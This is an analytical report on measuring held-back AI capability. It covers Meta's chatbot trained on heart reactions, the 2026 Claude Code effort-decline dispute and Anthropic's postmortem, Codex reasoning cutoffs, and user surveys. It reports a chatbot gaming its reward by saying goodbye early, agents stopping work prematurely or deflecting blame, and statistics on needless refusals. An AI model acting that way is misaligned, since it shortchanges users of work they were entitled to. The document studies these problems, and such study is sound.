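*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of this kind of trade-off at Meta. The company trained a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions, a heart that users leave on about one message in a thousand. The most heavily trained version got 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It was also the version most inclined to stop early. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.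 In some conversations it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, scores from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the number of hearts users actually gave. But the model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

Rewarding longer conversations has different side effects. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used conversations with Meta's BlenderBot to train several scoring models, each to predict a different user reaction. For each message, BlenderBot wrote 20 possible replies and a scoring model picked one. Favouring replies that users were likely to answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human raters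 liked these replies no better than the originals. Favouring replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words lowered the shares to 8.5% and 6%, and the raters preferred these replies to the originals.

The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, so each version was probably judged on about 200 replies. If so, unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25, which could easily be chance, and controversial replies rose from 34 to 49, which is less likely to be. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may provoke people into answering. An analyst who took long conversations as a sign that the model was helping would count those arguments as successes.

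Meta's later work on character chatbots relied less on such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta kept only two of the five signals it describes testing for selecting training data: whether the user continued within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. It relied mainly on trained reviewers, whom it asked directly whether each reply was a needless refusal. Over 15 versions, needless refusals in real users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, according to automatic checks, but they were still at about 20% in Meta's internal conversations. The internal conversations may have been more provocative. Meta also measured refusals differently, using a model judge for internal conversations and fixed rules for users' conversations, and the rules may have missed some refusals.

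## Measuring effort in agent logs: the Claude Code complaints of 2026

Clicks and edits show how people reacted to a model's work, while an agent's log also shows the work itself because it lists every tool call, such as opening a file, searching a project or changing a line of code. An analyst can use these records to measure effort by checking how much the agent read before it changed anything, how often it stopped early, and how long it thought. In spring 2026 a developer analyzed two months of Claude Code sessions this way and concluded that the model was thinking far less than before. Anthropic later admitted to three mistakes, but only two fell within those two months, and neither explains why the decline began when it did.

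The complaint appeared on GitHub at the start of April, from an account belonging to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Ben Vanik, who works on the same kind of low-level software, said on the forum Hacker News that he wrote the analysis. He posted the full version under his GitHub name, benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

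Claude Code saves a file for each session on the user's computer. Vanik had 6,852 of these files from four projects, dated January 30 to April 1. They contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are stretches of reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts.

### Reads, edits and interruptions

Vanik divided most of the data into three periods:

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
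|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The first measure divides the number of times the model opened a file by the number of times it changed one. Early on, the model typically read the file it meant to change, then related files and tests, and then made a small edit. Later it often read only the file it meant to change. The second measure counts edits to files that the model had not opened in its recent tool calls. Some of these edits inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it.

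An interruption is a press of the Escape key while the model is working. In the last nine days of the data, interruptions reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, about 12 times the early rate. A change of mind is a phrase such as "oh wait" or "let me reconsider" in the model's output.

None of these measures directly shows whether the code was good. An agent may reopen a file because it is being thorough or because it is lost. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), a controlled experiment with Claude Code, treats returns to a file the agent has already edited as a sign of uncertainty. The same returns would raise Vanik's ratio and make the agent look more careful.

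An agent can also learn what a file contains without opening it, for example from lines quoted in an error message or a summary from a subagent, a second agent it starts to do part of the job. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) used a more exact method on 24,957 edits from 7,929 Claude Code sessions. For each name or symbol in an edit, the researchers recorded whether it had first appeared in a file the agent read, in the output of a program it ran, or somewhere else, such as the user's prompt. They ignored anything the agent wrote in ten or more projects, since it probably knew those terms already. They also estimated how many links would arise by chance by checking how often edits matched the output of an unrelated session. Applying this method to Vanik's logs would separate edits the model made blindly from edits based on information it got without opening the file.

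More effort doesn't reliably produce better results either. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared ten combinations of model and software on repairing robot programs. DeepSeek V4 used the most thinking tokens, 69,200 per round of feedback, and improved its score by 6 points. GPT-6 Sol used 3,200 and improved by 20 points. Across the ten combinations, the amount of thinking had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with improvement. However, these comparisons are between different models, and a single model may still do worse when it thinks less than it used to.

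### Phrases that a script caught

Vanik also wrote a script that checks the last message whenever the model stops. If the message contains a phrase such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" or "not caused by my", the script prompts the model to continue. Vanik reports that the script fired 173 times between March 8 and March 25, and never before March 8.

The zero is probably meaningless. Vanik added each phrase after the model had tried to stop too soon, and a script that runs only when the model stops cannot count anything that happened before it was installed. He could have searched the older transcripts for the same phrases, but the report doesn't say he did. Such a search would probably have found some matches, because the list includes phrases with innocent uses, such as "known issue", "existing bug" and "getting long". Adding phrases over time would also raise the count even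 if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

The totals don't agree either. The daily counts add up to 176 and the counts by category add up to 149, even though the daily counts supposedly leave out one of the projects. The script is good evidence that in March the model often stopped early, since each phrase on the list came from a real case, but it is not evidence that the model never did so in February.

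### Thinking length from a signature

Anthropic began hiding the text of the model's thinking on March 5, and from March 12 Vanik's logs contained none of it. Each thinking block has a signature, a coded string that stays in the log even when the text is hidden. In the 7,146 blocks where Vanik had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, so he used the signatures to estimate the length of the hidden thinking. He appears, from the published figures, to have divided the length of each signature by about 2.65.

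His estimate of the median block's length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After March 12 it was about 600. Most of the fall came while the text was still visible, so it does not depend on estimating the length of hidden text. The later figures do depend on such estimates, and after March 12 no visible text remained to check that the conversion still worked.

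The median has two other weaknesses. It leaves out turns in which Claude skips thinking because, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains, those turns have no thinking block. If the model thought for 600 characters on half of its turns and not at all on the rest, the median block would still be 600 characters long. The median would also fall if a model divided the same amount of thinking into more blocks, so the model would appear to think less. Adding up all the thinking in each task would avoid both problems.

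### Cherny's two replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and then on Hacker News, as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the text changed only what users saw, not how much the model thought. If so, the report's main argument fails, because it relied on quality declining at the same time as the text disappeared. Cherny also wrote that hiding the text saved the time needed to summarize the thinking. This suggests that the text in Vanik's logs was always a summary, in which case his character counts are useful for comparing one week with another but don't show how much the model actually thought.

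Cherny offered two explanations for the drop in February. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. It had also lowered the default effort from high to medium on March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account). Only the first change came early enough to explain a drop in February.

Other users replied that their sessions were poor even at high effort, and one sent Cherny the identifiers of several conversations. Cherny read five transcripts and confirmed from Anthropic's records that every request had been set to high effort. The model had done no thinking in the turns where it invented details, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep thinking were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little thinking, and suggested turning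 it off while the company investigated.

This is better evidence than anything in Vanik's report, because Cherny could see the effort setting, the amount of thinking and the mistakes in the same sessions. The turns also don't match AWS's description of the same feature, in which Claude always thinks at high effort. But five transcripts from a dissatisfied user are a small, unrepresentative sample. Of the users who tried the suggested fix, one reported a huge difference, but the one who had supplied the transcripts soon posted new failures.

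### The postmortem

On April 23 Anthropic published its findings. It had traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking | March 26 – April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 – April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

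Anthropic had told users about the lower default in a pop-up message and later added reminders, but most people left the setting at medium. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported in mid-April that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Cowork or the desktop app.

The bug came from a change meant to make resuming an idle session cheaper. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older thinking once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of thinking on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

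The third change added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic's engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The lower default, the bug and the instruction to write less were all faults in the harness. Anthropic could undo them without retraining a model, so all three held back capability the model still had. The postmortem confirms that the changes happened and that Anthropic considers them harmful. But Anthropic published a measured effect only for the instruction, so the postmortem doesn't show how much of the users' trouble each change caused.

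Anthropic's staff missed the problems for several reasons. Many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and automatic tests rarely leave a session idle that long. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Each change reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic had also tested the instruction to write less for several weeks on a narrower set of evaluations and found nothing wrong.

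A 3% drop is also hard to detect. Suppose a model passes 70% of an evaluation's tasks and a new prompt lowers that rate by three percentage points. An engineer would need about 3,700 independent attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No single user could notice a drop of that size in ordinary work, and a company could easily miss it.

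### Which of the report's claims hold up

The report was right that something had gone wrong with Claude Code in March, but its explanation is less convincing, mainly because of the dates. In Vanik's weekly figures, the number of reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default. It then declined gradually to 1.6 by the end of March. The bug could have affected only the last week of the data, and the instruction to write less came after the data ended.

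The lower default may not have affected Vanik, who wrote in the Hacker News thread that thinking had been shallow for a month even with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off. He also wrote that thinking had fallen to about a tenth of its former depth, whereas his report estimates a little over a quarter.

The bug fits the end of the record better. Interruptions nearly doubled in the nine days from March 24, and someone who moves between many sessions will leave some idle for more than an hour. But the report doesn't compare idle sessions with continuous ones, and only that comparison would show whether the bug was responsible.

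Adaptive thinking is the most plausible cause of the February decline. It was introduced on February 9, and Cherny's transcripts show how it could do harm. However, Anthropic did not include it among the three causes, and the ratio of reads to edits had already fallen sharply before the switch. The model made 21.8 reads per edit in the first three days of the data, January 30 to February 1, and 6.3 the following week. That fall was proportionally slightly larger than the one from 6.6 to 2.0 that drew so much attention.

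The early period also contains much less work than the later two. The 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of the total, so there were about 1,200 edits in all. The same calculation gives about 14,400 for the second period and 14,900 for the third. The early interruption rate is based on only about 15 interruptions. Dozens of edits may belong to one task, so a few unusual tasks could have produced the early figures. If every edit were independent, 1,200 would be enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the rise from 6.2% to 33.7%.

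Vanik was also changing how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March he was running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The growth seems to have begun earlier, since his edits rose from about 80 a day in the first period to about 620 in the second. Different work needs different amounts of reading. An agent might make eight reads per edit when it repairs old code and one when it writes new code. If repairs fell from 80% of its edits to 14%, its overall ratio would fall from 6.6 to 2.0, even though it was as careful as before at both kinds of work. That would be a very large shift, but a smaller one could still account for part of the decline.

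Running more agents affects the other measures too. In March, 26% of requests came from subagents. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent edits it, the edit may look as if it was made without reading the file. A developer with ten sessions open may interrupt more because he has less time to let a doubtful one continue. Experienced users tend to interrupt agents more often anyway.

The report's most dramatic figure, an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March, is unreliable. For February, Vanik counted 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests. Each prompt needs at least one request, so the records must be incomplete.

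Claude Opus 4.6, the model under study, wrote the report. The closing note includes a request to Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think" and an admission that the model cannot tell from the inside how deeply it is thinking. If the model had become as careless as the report claims, its analysis needed careful checking, and the mismatched totals suggest that nobody checked it. The counts would be simple for someone else to repeat, but only with access to Vanik's private logs.

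### Was Anthropic rationing thinking?

Vanik believed that Anthropic reduced thinking for subscribers when its computers were busy, but his own data don't support this. After the text disappeared, the estimated median length of thinking was higher during working hours on the American west coast (589 characters) than outside them (485). The report points to greater variation from hour to hour. The highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times before. But the highest median comes from 13 blocks recorded at 1 a.m. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio is again about 2.6.

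Anthropic denied the charge in its postmortem, stating that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude, was unaffected. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes a company statement that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. These statements are compatible, because lowering the default is different from secretly cutting thinking when demand is high. A lower default saves computing power at every hour, and Anthropic acknowledged that the lower default had helped users stay within their usage limits.

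Some users still doubted Anthropic's account. A developer in the Hacker News thread had used Claude through another company's harness since December and reported the same decline, which would be odd if the faults were only in Anthropic's own products. InfoQ (2026) also reports a complaint that the postmortem did not discuss how much work Claude Code passes to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. No published measurements settle either point.

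The existing outside measurements are weak. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference is very small, and it is between two models, not one model before and after a change. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and how many tasks it completed. Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined these into one figure.

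### Two investigations of OpenAI's Codex

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its own coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. The team trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on details of each request such as the software version, time of day and hardware type. It then ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods pointed to slightly worse results on some older machines, and OpenAI removed those machines.

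Long sessions were another cause. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex asks the model to summarise it and starts again from the summary. This happened in a growing share of sessions, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A separate bug, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Changes to the prompts over the previous two months were harmless. OpenAI found no single large fault to explain a steady decline.

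The second investigation came from a user, vguptaa45. In June 2026, *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering at 516/1034/1552* reported that GPT-5.5's thinking often stopped at exactly 516 tokens, with smaller clusters at 1,034 and 1,552, each 518 tokens above the last. This finding is harder to dismiss than Vanik's main one because a change in the user's work could shorten thinking on average but wouldn't make it stop repeatedly at exactly 516 tokens. The pattern suggests a fixed limit somewhere in the system.

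*GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) reports that the audit covered 390,195 responses, of which 3,363 stopped at 516 reasoning tokens. It gives a rate of 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for other models. These cannot be shares of all responses, because only about 0.9% of the total stopped at 516. They may be shares of the responses with longer thinking.

Another user then ran one hard problem ten times. Four attempts stopped at 516 tokens and were wrong, while six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were right. If stopping at 516 tokens were unrelated to failure, the chance that the four wrong answers would be exactly the four short attempts would be 1 in 210. Because the problem was the same every time, this is good evidence that the model could do the task and sometimes stopped too soon, though it is only one problem. OpenAI had not explained the cause when the article appeared in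 July.

### How to run a better audit

A developer who suspects an agent has started doing less could avoid most of the weaknesses in Vanik's report by working in this order.

1. **Keep the logs.** By default Claude Code deletes old sessions after a few weeks, and Vanik had lost most of January. He now recommends keeping them for a year. The record should include the model and effort setting for every request. The robotics experiment described above could not report the effort level on some of its machines because nobody had recorded it.

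2. **Choose the measures first.** The analyst should write down each definition before looking at the disputed period and then apply it to every session, old and new. A list of phrases is fine if it covers the whole record and someone reads a sample of the matches. At least one measure should concern results, such as whether the tests passed, since an agent can read less and still do good work.

3. **Hold the mix of tasks steady.** The simplest way is to compare the same kind of task in the same project, or to give the agent a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* ran each version of its 33 tasks ten times, which also shows how much results vary by chance. Large public collections don't remove the problem. When the survival rate of agents' code rose between two releases of Baumann and colleagues' data, the number of projects had also more than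 tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85% to 68.8%.

4. **Record every change of version.** Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the releases of Claude Code by date, which an analyst can match to the version in each log. Release notes may leave out changes to the system prompt, so it helps to save the full text that the software sends to the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) did this for five coding agents. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool and cut the text from 77,601 characters to 20,380. After a change like that, the number of tool calls of each kind may shift even if the model works just as hard.

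5. **Switch the suspected setting back.** If the old setting restores the old results on the same tasks, the setting was probably to blame. The best version assigns each task to the old or new setting at random, so that a change in the work cannot favour one of them, and repeats each task several times, as in the reruns described later.

Outsiders can also check whether other people's logs changed on the same dates. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a public collection of real coding sessions with prompts, tool calls and the tokens used at each step. Nearly all of it comes from GitHub's Copilot agent, so it could not have settled the argument about Claude Code, but it would help with a similar complaint about Copilot.

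Changing one setting at a time is important in the last step. Vanik said he had raised effort to the maximum and turned off adaptive thinking, and that neither had helped. But a commenter in the same thread pointed out that, according to Claude Code's documentation, turning off adaptive thinking replaces the effort setting with a fixed budget. With both changes in place, the maximum effort setting may have had no effect, in which case Vanik's experience would not show whether it could have fixed the problem.

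## Asking users where the model fell short

Users know things that logs don't record. Someone who asks for a packing list may be nervous about a first trip abroad, and someone who asks for a draft contract may have a lawyer rewrite most of it the next day. A chemist who once got an invented reference may never ask for references again, so there is no failed request to find. Researchers learn about these things through interviews, surveys, diaries and reporting forms built into the product. A report is especially useful if it identifies a particular conversation. In the Claude Code dispute, Cherny found the turns with no thinking because a user had sent him the identifiers.

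### Bad answers that ChatGPT users remembered

In an early study of this kind, *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked 107 people to review 30 days of their own ChatGPT conversations and pick out replies that had disappointed them. Participants sorted each reply into one or more of seven categories, rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10, and pointed to the message, if any, in which they had tried to fix the problem. They submitted 511 replies. The researchers removed conversations that participants barely remembered, conversations held for fun, and those with any model other than GPT-3.5, which left 377 replies from 94 people.

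| Complaint | Share of complaints | Average severity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what the user wanted | 32.2% | 5.56 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 20.5% | 5.09 |
| Wrong format, length or tone | 20.3% | 6.14 |
| Inaccurate | 15.9% | 6.52 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 5.2% | 4.81 |
| Refused to answer | 5.2% | 6.37 |
| Unethical or biased | 0.8% | 6.25 |

Misread requests drew the most complaints, but accuracy problems scored highest on severity, so a company's priorities would depend on which measure it used. The severity scores are close together, however, and Kim and colleagues report a significant difference only between inaccurate answers and overly general ones. Refusals were rare but upset people nearly as much as errors did, and users often ended the conversation after a refusal. One participant who gave up reported "not looking forward to explaining myself any further than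 my original prompt".

The shares describe what people chose to submit, not how often ChatGPT failed. Participants also earned £0.75 for each additional bad reply they submitted, which gave them a reason to include replies with only minor faults.

In about a third of cases, participants had done nothing about the bad reply. Otherwise, they usually spelled out what they wanted, which they rated the most effective approach, at 6.0 out of 10. But this usually gives the model new information, so its success is weak evidence of held-back capability. Repeating the request with little or no change scored 4.0. In two cases the user repeated it with added emphasis, such as capital letters, and both attempts scored 1.

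Users resolved 28% of their disappointments. The abstract states that 72% remained unresolved "even when using tactics", but that figure includes the third of cases in which nobody tried any. Among the cases where someone did, the success rate works out at about 42%. (One passage gives 58%, which fits the other figures only if it is the failure rate.)

Participants' complaints varied with their knowledge of language models. Those who rated their knowledge low complained more that answers were too general (27% of their complaints, against 18% for the high-knowledge group) and that ChatGPT refused (9% against 4%). The high-knowledge group complained more about accuracy (17% against 12%), although the abstract mistakenly reports the reverse. Novices may have missed errors that others caught. Kim and colleagues suggest that news stories about ChatGPT writing poems and songs had raised novices'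 expectations of originality.

The groups also responded differently to bad replies. Novices more often sent the same request again (15% of their responses, against 6%) and found this less effective. The high-knowledge group pointed out errors three times as often. Novices did nothing after 39% of bad replies, compared with 31% for the others, but this difference disappears when each person counts equally (44% against 47%), so it may come from a few people who submitted many replies.

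### Notes made during the conversation

People can record a disappointment more accurately as it happens than a month later. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models and write private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The participants wrote 10,174 notes, which the models could not see. In one example, a person preparing for a trip got a standard checklist and noted that it was generic and ignored the conference they were attending. Their next message only asked for a structured breakdown, which in a log would look like a satisfied user moving on to the next step.

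That example may be typical. In the same dataset, 57% of users' messages extended or built on the earlier task, and only 2.9% retried or revised it, so searching for repeated requests would probably miss much of the disappointment users recorded in their notes. Leading models also did poorly at inferring the notes from the conversation, which is consistent with the poor results Saito and colleagues got when they tried to detect dissatisfaction from text.

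The notes have their own bias. Participants were paid volunteers who chose their own two tasks and had ten minutes for each, so little depended on the answers. Stopping to write down a reaction may also make people more critical.

### Interviews by the thousand

Until recently, researchers had to choose between a few long interviews and many short questionnaires. Anthropic (2025) tried to avoid this choice with Anthropic Interviewer, in which Claude drafts a plan for researchers to edit, conducts text interviews of 10 to 15 minutes, and helps analyse them. The first test covered 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 people from a general range of jobs, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists.

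The scientists gave the clearest account of requests that logs miss because users never make them. They used AI to review literature, write and code, but mostly not to form hypotheses or design experiments. Yet 91% wanted more help from AI with their research. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews, while technical limits came up in 27%. One mathematician said that checking the output took about as long as doing the work.

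These answers show unmet demand, but not that the models of 2025 could have met it. They also go out of date, because someone who decided in 2025 that AI was no good at hypotheses may not have checked whether a newer model is better.

Anthropic then invited Claude.ai users in general to a similar interview during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 81% thought AI had taken at least a step towards what they most wanted from it. Claude sorted 18.9% of the answers under "AI hasn't delivered". That category is a poor measure of held-back capability because it combines unreliable AI output with things no chatbot can do, such as cleaning the windows and emptying the dishwasher, which one German respondent wanted.

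The interviewer also asked how AI might develop in ways that went against people's values or hopes. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, and 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted. The second figure is a poor estimate of over-refusal because it counts people with a concern, whether or not a model had ever refused them, and covers every company's products. Anthropic separately counted people who, anywhere in the interview, described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions. They made up 37% of the total, and about four in five of them had experienced the problem themselves.

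The sample included only people who were still using Claude, so it missed those who had given up on it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns. Both the sample and the question order probably made the answers more favourable.

### When reports and records disagree

People's descriptions of their own use often don't match the records. Among the professionals, 65% described AI's main role as helping them with their work and 35% as doing it for them. In Claude's logs, 47% of tasks fell into the first category and 49% into the second. The measures aren't quite the same, since one counts people and the other tasks. Anthropic also suggests that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which the logs wouldn't show, or that they may see their use as more collaborative than it is.

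*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 participants' reports of how they used AI with the chat histories they donated. Participants first reported their most frequent ways of using AI for personal questions, such as asking it to make a decision or to suggest other perspectives. Only 12 correctly named their most common use from eight options, while random guessing would have given six or seven correct answers. Asking the AI to decide was the most common use in the histories but came third in the reports. Participants may have understood the categories differently from how the labelling model applied them, although 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis was accurate.

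Users are especially likely to overlook small requests. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% used it when they had to do the task. A survey about where models fall short will therefore overrepresent large, memorable tasks. *Beyond Training* (2025) found that office workers often felt they were underusing Copilot and recommended checking such impressions against usage data.

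*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a pop-up survey whose answers the researchers linked to automatic labels of the same users' conversations. They did this partly because self-reports may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. A provider could look for held-back capability in the same way, by asking users "Did you get what you needed?" and comparing each answer with a model's label for that conversation. Conversations where the two disagree would be worth examining.

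### What users cannot know

Users can report that an answer disappointed them. Even if they remember it perfectly, though, they can't tell whether the model held back capability, because they have no better answer from the model to compare it with. Someone who gets a three-line reply knows that it is short, but not whether the system prompt limited its length, whether more reasoning would have helped, or whether the task was beyond the model.

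People are worst placed to notice a model's shortfall in work they could not do before AI, so they may not be disappointed by it. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the most common productivity gain was being able to do new kinds of task. The Decoder's *Claude survey* puts the share at 48% of those who described a specific gain, against 40% for speed. A butcher who builds a first app with Claude may be delighted with code that a programmer would recognise as far below the model's best.

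Experience with a model may help users judge what it can do. In the survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, people who handed whole tasks to Claude more often also thought AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have learned this by delegating, or they may have delegated because they already believed it.

Public complaints can also affect users' answers, because people who hear that a model has got worse may blame it for failures they would previously have put down to bad luck. To check for this, a provider could ask the same questions about a model that hasn't changed. If the complaint rate rises by ten percentage points for the suspect model and by eight for the other, most of the rise probably doesn't come from a change in the model. Dismissing complaints because they have become common would still be a mistake. Anthropic's staff at first took the Claude Code reports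 for ordinary variation, but the reports described real faults.

### Showing users a better answer

A provider could take a random sample of recent requests from users who agree to take part, and rerun each one with the same model under better conditions, such as a higher reasoning effort. It would then show each user the original reply and the new one, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which would have served them better and why. Users should be able to answer "both" or "neither." They would be reading their own conversations, so staff wouldn't need to read them.

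The reasons users give matter as much as their choice. "It remembered my allergy" suggests that the model already had the information but failed to use it the first time, while "It guessed that I have children" suggests that the model got lucky.

The weakness of this design is that people may recognise a reply they have already read. They might prefer the new one because it is new, or the old one because they have already acted on it. The provider could instead compare two fresh replies, one from the original conditions and one from the better ones, and ask about the original reply separately. If the conditions make no difference, each fresh reply should win about half of the decisive votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% at the 5% significance level, the provider would need about 200 decisive votes. For a win rate of 55% it would need about 780, which is still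 far smaller than the surveys above.

Both replies must also appear on screen in the same way. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. When someone asked a question that a model had answered before, the site sometimes showed the stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one that appeared gradually. The 265 answers that visitors saw both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. A provider that showed a stored original beside a reply still being generated could therefore find a large gap in quality where none existed.

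Voters also described the instant versions as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, even though the words were identical. So the reasons people give for a choice are useful clues, but they can be wrong even when people are sincere.

A side-by-side vote also leaves out the downside of waiting. On compar:IA, doubling the wait for the first exchange reduced the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points. A user might prefer the more carefully reasoned answer in a comparison but have been better off with the quick one at the time. The provider should tell users how long each reply took, perhaps after the first vote, and ask whether the one they preferred was worth the wait.

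The studies that come closest to this design each lack part of it. On compar:IA, the voters are the people who wrote the questions, but they usually compare different models, so a win doesn't show that the losing model could have done better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, some rewrites draw only on the conversation and so use the same information as the original replies, but a model judge rather than the user picks the winner. Kim and colleagues had users look at disappointing replies they had received, but gave them no alternatives to compare.

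Even the original user is not always the best judge. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 22 of the 52 participants leaned towards wanting AI to help them reach their own conclusions on personal questions, and only six towards being told what to do, even though asking for a decision was their most common use. Someone who asks for a decision but would rather reach their own might vote for a reply that doesn't do what they asked, and the provider would have to decide whether the request or the later preference counts. On factual questions, a user may choose the more convincing of two wrong answers. For a tax calculation, someone should check the arithmetic in both replies before counting the vote.

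## Comparing what people use with what models can do

AI companies also use their logs to argue that most people get far less from AI models than they could. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang" in its coding agent, and OpenAI describes a capability overhang affecting whole countries. If they are right, far more help goes unused than anyone could find by checking disappointing replies one at a time. But the companies base these claims on measures such as working time and word counts, which are only loosely related to how much help people needed or got.

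### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Clio to analyse millions of interactions with agents. Its main measure for Claude Code is the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

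That rise was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected a sharp jump with each new model if capability were the only cause. People may have been learning to trust the agent with longer jobs, which would mean existing models could already do more than people let them. As further evidence, Anthropic reports that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

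The staff figures are the weaker evidence. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, and a better model would also succeed more often with less help, so the trend may reflect growing capability rather than unused capability. The smooth curve is more persuasive, although Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would spread any jump over a week. Anthropic also lists improvements to Claude Code as a possible cause. If those improvements made the long turns possible, users had been missing help that Anthropic could have supplied, but if people just began attempting bigger projects, they may not have wanted that help before.

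The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes, and all of these come from experienced users. If newcomers double the number of turns without adding any that long, the share falls to one in two thousand and the 99.9th percentile drops, even though experienced users are working as they did before.

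### Why 42 minutes and five hours are not comparable

METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a human expert nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasts about 42 minutes, but that is how long the agent takes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code may already be close to METR's estimate. Anthropic doesn't try to convert one number into the other, because the length of a turn also depends on the speed of the model and of the user's computer.

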